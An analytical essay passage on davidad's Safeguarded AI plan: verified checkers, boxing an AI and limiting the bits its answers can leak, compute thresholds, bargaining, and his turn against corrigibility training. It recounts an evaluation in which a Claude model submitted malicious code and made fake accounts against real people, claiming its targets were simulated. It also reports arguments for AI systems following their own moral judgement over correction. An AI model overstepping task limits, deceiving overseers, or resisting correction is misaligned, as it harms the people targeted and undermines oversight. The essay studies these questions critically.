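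To handle errors that remain in the model, Ammann would add a monitor that compares predictions with incoming data and hands control to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. The main policy then only has to keep the system in states from which the backup can still rescue it, and the verifier can check this a few steps at a time. She pointed out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can inspect them.

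Her reply shows that a model can be incomplete and still useful, but somebody has to establish that it leaves out nothing dangerous, and no proof inside the model can do that. For example, the certificate for the small reservoir above is valid because the model has no overflow. A real reservoir loses water when it is full, and if the weekly odds stay the same, it will eventually run dry, however large it is. A monitor would notice the first spill in time, but it would be much less useful against an error whose first sign is the catastrophe.

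Ammann also said that the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. This limit makes the approach more believable as engineering, but leaves open whether using it in such fields would be enough to end the acute risk period, in which the decisions of a few people may matter a great deal.

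### Keeping the AI in the box

All of this assumes that the AI searching for plans cannot tamper with the checker (problem 8) or escape (problem 12). For problem 8, davidad proposes verifying the computing environment and the checker beforehand. He argues that this doesn't require an endless chain of checkers, because people can verify a checker by hand with a proof assistant such as Lean. The system should also run deterministically, so that nothing outside can influence it through unplanned channels.

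His evidence that this can work is HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Ammann recounts in her 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that it produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including some for a manned helicopter. One component was seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code had taken about 27 person-years. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed a proof that seL4 isolates programs from one another on AArch64, a common processor design. The proof depends on a published list of assumptions.

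HACMS is good evidence that people can build software that resists skilled human attackers. A data centre for training AI is a much larger system, and software is only one way out of it. In its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone, without tricking staff, tampering with suppliers or using similar methods. For the rest, davidad relies on physical security and on limiting the complexity of the plans that leave the box, so they have little room for hidden content.

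Ammann and davidad have since described a stricter version of that limit. If 1,024 designs for a face mask are equally good, an AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one of them. davidad would add perhaps fifty tiebreakers to the specification, such as the smoothest shape and then the most even curvature, until only one design is best. The AI must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer qualifies. It can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can convey.

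The limit applies to each question, so a thousand questions could still leak up to a thousand bits, and the timing of the answers must not leak any more. Even a unique answer can be unsafe, because if the specification omits the wetland, the only plan that satisfies it may drain the wetland.

It also restricts what the AI can do. In the 2026 interview, davidad guessed that tasks for which people could write such specifications generate 5–12% of GDP. He called that a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could offer. Hatfield-Dodds had argued that verified software would not compete with machine learning at what it does best, and davidad's figure seems to support this, since it leaves about nine-tenths of the economy to other methods. Davidad now considers boxing itself "the easy part". He thinks people could build containers that would hold a superintelligence for at least 20 or 30 years,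 although the highest standard of security is still a few years away.

### ARIA's programme as a practical test

ARIA's original programme thesis, published in early 2024, described a plan to test the whole approach. One group of researchers would build the modelling languages and tools, another would develop AI that could use them, and others would apply the results to physical systems such as supply chains. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper. By April 2025 the applications part had nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That June, ARIA invited bids for £18 million to fund a single machine-learning team.

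ARIA never chose an applicant for the £18 million. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), davidad explains that each new frontier model had exceeded his expectations, so general-purpose AI would probably acquire most of the needed skills anyway. He had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. He told ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" They stopped it, and ARIA moved the money to the tools.

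Next, ARIA cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, the new director, wrote in her May 2026 thesis that the changes were made because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot break. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's call for the projects provided for an independent team to attack the results in every eight-week cycle, because a specification can omit a real line of attack.

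The change makes practical sense because software gives quick feedback and AI has made attacks on it easier. But it also means testing the approach where a world model is easiest to write, since a program's behaviour is much better defined than a river's. The projects could all succeed without giving us much evidence about whether anybody can model a river basin well enough, let alone a planet.

There is still little to try out on that question. When davidad gave the 2026 interview, a theory of how to combine different kinds of models was due in September, in a document hundreds of pages long. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme ends. Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many AI agents build them together, was at an early stage. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a team on supermartingale certificates as active and Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning theory as closed.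 In 2022 davidad thought the plan would take five to ten years. In the interview he said it would have had to be ready already to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

Proof search has moved much faster. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's code, down to the machine instructions, in about 6.5 million lines of computer-checked proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to do similar work on 123 open-source libraries. davidad was right that AI could find proofs too long for people to write and that a small program could check them. The Signal proofs still depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. To prove a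 plan safe for a river basin, somebody would have to write the equivalent for rain, pipes and chemistry.

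## Human agreement and AI values: compute limits, bargaining and davidad's change of view

A safe plan for the river basin, or for the planet, does little good if somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first (problem 11). The AI that finds the plan is also dangerous, because any system able to end the acute risk period could also cause a catastrophe (problem 3). davidad's answers to both problems depend more on governments than on mathematics. In 2023, dangerous AI abilities seemed to him to need a great deal of computing hardware, which he thought governments could control as they control other dangerous materials.

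### Limits on computing power

In *Compute Thresholds* (July 2023), davidad proposed rules with two limits on the computation that goes into a model. Above the lower limit, the Frontier threshold, state or international inspectors must oversee the training run. They test the model for dangerous abilities as it trains and can pause the run if the precautions look inadequate. Above the higher limit, the Horizon threshold, the rules forbid training unless a supermajority of an international expert board finds the developer's safety case convincing and the representatives of all the parties agree.

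The rules give no starting numbers for the thresholds, but they specify how both change. The thresholds rise slightly every day so that the end of a pause doesn't bring a sudden jump in abilities. When somebody discovers a more efficient way to train, they fall quickly after the expert board votes.

Under davidad's rules, a developer must also count the operations used to train the earlier models that a new model was built from or whose output it was trained on. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to improve a base model that took 6 × 10²⁵ to train. If the
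data for this run came from a third model that took 5 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁶, although the company's latest run used less than a sixth of that.

A figure from Anthropic shows that such limits may be hard to enforce. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that level. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news really bad for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

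davidad's rules allow for some of this. They would probably give higher totals for models trained on the output of earlier models, and the thresholds are supposed to fall as methods improve. But if training becomes ten times as efficient, a threshold has to fall tenfold to keep the same abilities out of reach, and inspectors then have many more data centres to watch. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on it could slow developers down. They look much less able to hold for the decades that davidad's plan might need.

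### A fair bargain

Governments that accept such limits still have to agree on what the permitted AI should do. davidad thinks they owe everybody a plan that comes as close as possible to a fair improvement (problem 13). He also sees a practical benefit, because engineers and governments work together better if nobody has to hide their goals. His rule is to take models and specifications from all stakeholders and compute a *Nash bargaining solution*, using what a *random dictator* would give them as the baseline.

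Suppose two towns must choose one of three sites for a reservoir, and each scores the sites from 0 to 10. A coin toss would let one town choose the site. Town A would pick the first site and town B the second. Each town gives its own pick 10 and the other town's pick 2, so each expects (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points from the toss. The Nash solution is the option that gives both towns at least 6 points and has the largest product of gains, (a − 6) × (b − 6), where a and b are the two towns' scores for that option.

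| Site | Town A | Town B | Gains over 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near A | 10 | 2 | +4, −4 | Rejected, B loses |
| Near B | 2 | 10 | −4, +4 | Rejected, A loses |
| Between them | 7 | 7 | +1, +1 | Chosen, product 1 |

Neither town can gain by multiplying all its scores by 100 to make its preferences look stronger, because that also multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

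A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* saw a serious flaw in using a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. Some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a superintelligence would be very good at torture. If one person in a million is such a fanatic, a normal life scores 10, and the torture scores minus one billion, then the random dictator is worth about 10 − 1,000 = −990 to everybody else. They would do better to accept almost any deal, however miserable, so a tiny minority of fanatics could dictate terms to billions of people.

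davidad replied that the commenter had misread the rule. The dictator may choose only among *Pareto improvements*, changes that make nobody worse off, compared with a world that has no superintelligence. Torture makes the heretics worse off than they would be in that world, so it is never on the table. This does remove the threat.

The commenter replied with an example of two men, Gregg and Jeff. Both are deeply committed to seeing heretics suffer, but they define heresy differently, and everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. If clean water improves anybody's life, Gregg or Jeff considers the world worse. Two such people in a population of billions are therefore enough to rule out every improvement. davidad did not answer.

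His wording of the problem suggests a possible solution, since it asks for improvements both in people's well-being and by their own lights. If only well-being counted, Jeff's clean water would do Gregg no harm. The commenter similarly proposed giving each person influence over which preferences *about that person* the AI adopts. Either change would mean disregarding some sincere convictions. That seems acceptable, since constitutional rights already do this, but the bargain would no longer be neutral between everyone's values.

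### Minds that nobody had to trust

Superintelligences might also bargain with one another through a values handshake. Humans would be weak parties to such a deal (problem 9) because they can't verify a superintelligence's intentions or prove their own to it. In 2023, davidad proposed avoiding the need for a deal by keeping the AI in its box, which could work "without humans ever being terminally valued by AI systems".

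He also did not want to rely on AIs that think like people (problem 10), so his plan did not depend on trusting any AI's character. By 2026 he had largely reversed this position.

### Giving up on a general slowdown

The original plan assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt the same safe method or an equivalent one. davidad argued for international governance at the Bletchley AI summit in 2023, but in his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution he said it was no longer politically feasible. One reason was a Reuters report from late 2025 about a Chinese crash programme to do without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. China's leaders now had grounds to expect that they could catch up, so a deal to slow down made less sense to them. The other reason was that companies and governments had become less afraid of their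 own AI, and many would now rather race than have everyone slow down.

He did not welcome this. He said that humanity should pause for about 12 years if it were better coordinated. He also thought one kind of agreement was still possible. The United States and China could both keep their most capable models behind filters that block catastrophic uses, and stop publishing the weights, the files that let anyone run a model. Both could accept this because they would still be free to race in the economy and in weapons.

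Later events make his verdict on a slowdown look a little hasty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to chief executive Dario Amodei's call for developers to coordinate their pace. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied sympathetically in his December article. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that auditors could use companies' computing logs to check a slowdown with an error of about 6%, even if the companies tried to cheat. But these are proposals, mostly from American companies, and none solves the problem davidad raised about China.

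### How a model might learn to be good

davidad could accept the loss of a slowdown more easily because he had become much less afraid of the AI itself. He put the chance of doom in the seventies in 2022, at 5–8% in January 2026 and at under 5% in the later interview.

He had held a similar view when he was young, believing that a mind superhuman at everything would be superhuman at morality too. He changed his mind because DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying any human games, so it seemed that strategic skill could develop without human values. He kept questioning each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise. None impressed him until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to.

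He explains this by pointing out that language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before they are trained to pursue goals. To predict that writing well, they have to learn what people mean by good and evil. Experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest that they store this as something close to a single direction. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to praise Hitler. davidad infers that making a model better in one respect likewise makes it better in others.

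He thinks human writing leans slightly towards good, which gives models a favourable start. Developers can then have a model judge its own answers against a written set of principles and train it on those judgements. As the model improves, its judgements improve too, and training on them improves it further. He calls the range of starting points from which this process leads to real goodness a "basin". Rewarding a model only for passing tests works against this process, because a model can pass tests by deception. He blames such training for how often OpenAI's o3 lies. He expects the market to limit the damage, since customers don't want a model that lies to them.

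This is also an answer to problem 1. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), Vals and davidad discuss the usual objection that only a tiny share of possible minds would end up with good values. davidad agrees that specifying such a mind takes a vast amount of information, perhaps gigabits, and that nobody could write it into a reward formula. But he argues that human writing already contains this information, so a model trained on that writing begins in the right region. He adds that a model that has learned what is good may not act on it by default, and one that does may still fail to under pressure. He claims only that current models are in the basin.

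This rests on davidad's belief that some moral claims are simply true. He expects independent minds to converge on what is good, much as Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians found the same quadratic equation. He therefore opposes training for corrigibility. He says this training was important before AI systems had any wisdom, but now teaches them that they have no say in what they do. He wants an AI that is wholly devoted to serving others and refuses to be used for harm, and his model for it is the bodhisattva of Buddhist tradition.

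He still expects some AIs to misbehave, and relies on the majority to contain them. If 20 AIs work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on its users on a given day, the chance that a majority will do so on the same day is below one in 10²⁷, provided the failures are independent. But if all 20 share a flaw that makes them fail together, the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, or about 31% over a year. davidad therefore wants the group to include models from different companies, with different instructions.

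### Evidence that he cannot hand over

davidad's confidence comes largely from long conversations with models. He calls this evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". He also told listeners that it would be wrong to change their minds because of how convinced he was.

His numbers still depend heavily on it. He divides his remaining risk into roughly five parts of 1% each: that he is wrong about AI converging on wisdom, that solar farms crowd out the land people need for food, that somebody misuses biology, that a country strikes first with military AI, and that two strong but violent coalitions go to war. If being wrong about wisdom would make doom about 70% likely, as he believed in 2022, a 1% share means he is nearly 99% sure he is right. Somebody who gave him only a 70% chance of being right would get a risk of 21% from that part alone.

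Gabriel Alfour, who wants AI development to slow down, challenged davidad in January 2026 in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*. Alfour argued that nobody, human or machine, has found a single underlying structure of goodness. If somebody had, he said, whole classes of moral problems would have agreed solutions, as there are for integrals, and people would know how to settle disputes over abortion or design a democracy that works. davidad replied that physicists cannot yet reconcile quantum mechanics with gravity, and nobody concludes from this that there are no laws of physics. He predicted that the classic moral dilemmas would largely dissolve by 2032.

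Alfour's other objections are harder to answer because they don't depend on whether moral truths exist. He argued that a model can learn what people *think* is good more easily than what is good, and that as it improves at this, its failures become harder to notice. He said Claude regularly deceived him, and he expected a society of a million Claudes to do the same. davidad agreed that models often deceive their users and blamed the way developers train them to code and the hostile instructions they receive.

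Alfour also distrusted the method because, he said, anyone who talks to a model for a thousand hours is being trained by it. In the comments he added that if you keep objecting to a model's lies until you no longer see any, you may only have reached the limit of what you can detect. davidad said he still noticed subtle deceptions every day. But he conceded that he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared only about protecting his own judgement, and he wanted some people to stay uninfluenced by them. If the best evidence that a model is good comes from talking to it, we need to know whether its answers predict its behaviour.

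### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The models had access to the real internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 79 runs for the other models combined. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

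To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor.

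davidad had already offered an explanation for ruthless behaviour by Claude in business simulations. During training, Anthropic tells the model that it is in a test and that breaking the rules there is helpful, which he thinks teaches it that tests are games. This fits the model's talk of simulated targets. It fits less well with the attacks in situations where the model itself said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The findings fit his distinction between learning what is good and acting on it, but they weaken his main evidence, because Mythos 5 gave the right answer in conversation and did the wrong thing in practice.

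Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, which is a problem for a coalition that relies on its models failing independently. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the drop in attacks comes from better training or from the models recognizing tests.

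The incident is also a problem for davidad's case against corrigibility. He wants AI systems to rely on their own moral judgement, but Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task, often after concluding on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. A firm habit of staying within set limits would not have depended on the system's judgement.

### What his new view leaves unsolved

If davidad is right, many of his thirteen problems mostly go away, at least for AIs that act on what they have learned. Nobody has to write down human values (problem 1) or make such an AI accept correction (2). Its goals should generalise towards good in new situations (4), and it has no selfish reason to seek power (5) or fool its supervisors (7). Humans don't need to be equal parties in a deal between superintelligences that already care about them (9). The fact that human writing forms the AI's mind, which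 he had listed as a problem (10), becomes the main source of hope.

The problems that call for proof and security remain. davidad trusts good AIs to mean well but not to avoid mistakes, so somebody still has to check plans too complex for people to follow (6). Rogue AIs will still attack software (8) and try to escape containment (12). He now sees formal verification as a tool that well-meaning AIs could use to secure the world's software and prove things to one another.

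Dangerous capabilities (3) and rival developers (11) are, if anything, worse problems now, since davidad expects both rogue AI and very dangerous military AI. The fair bargain (13) is no closer either. He sees a 20–30% chance that power becomes concentrated in a somewhat dystopian way, without a catastrophe. He also thinks biological humans will inevitably have no power a century from now, and that this need not be bad for them. Many people would disagree, and in the 2023 list he promised them an improvement by their own standards.
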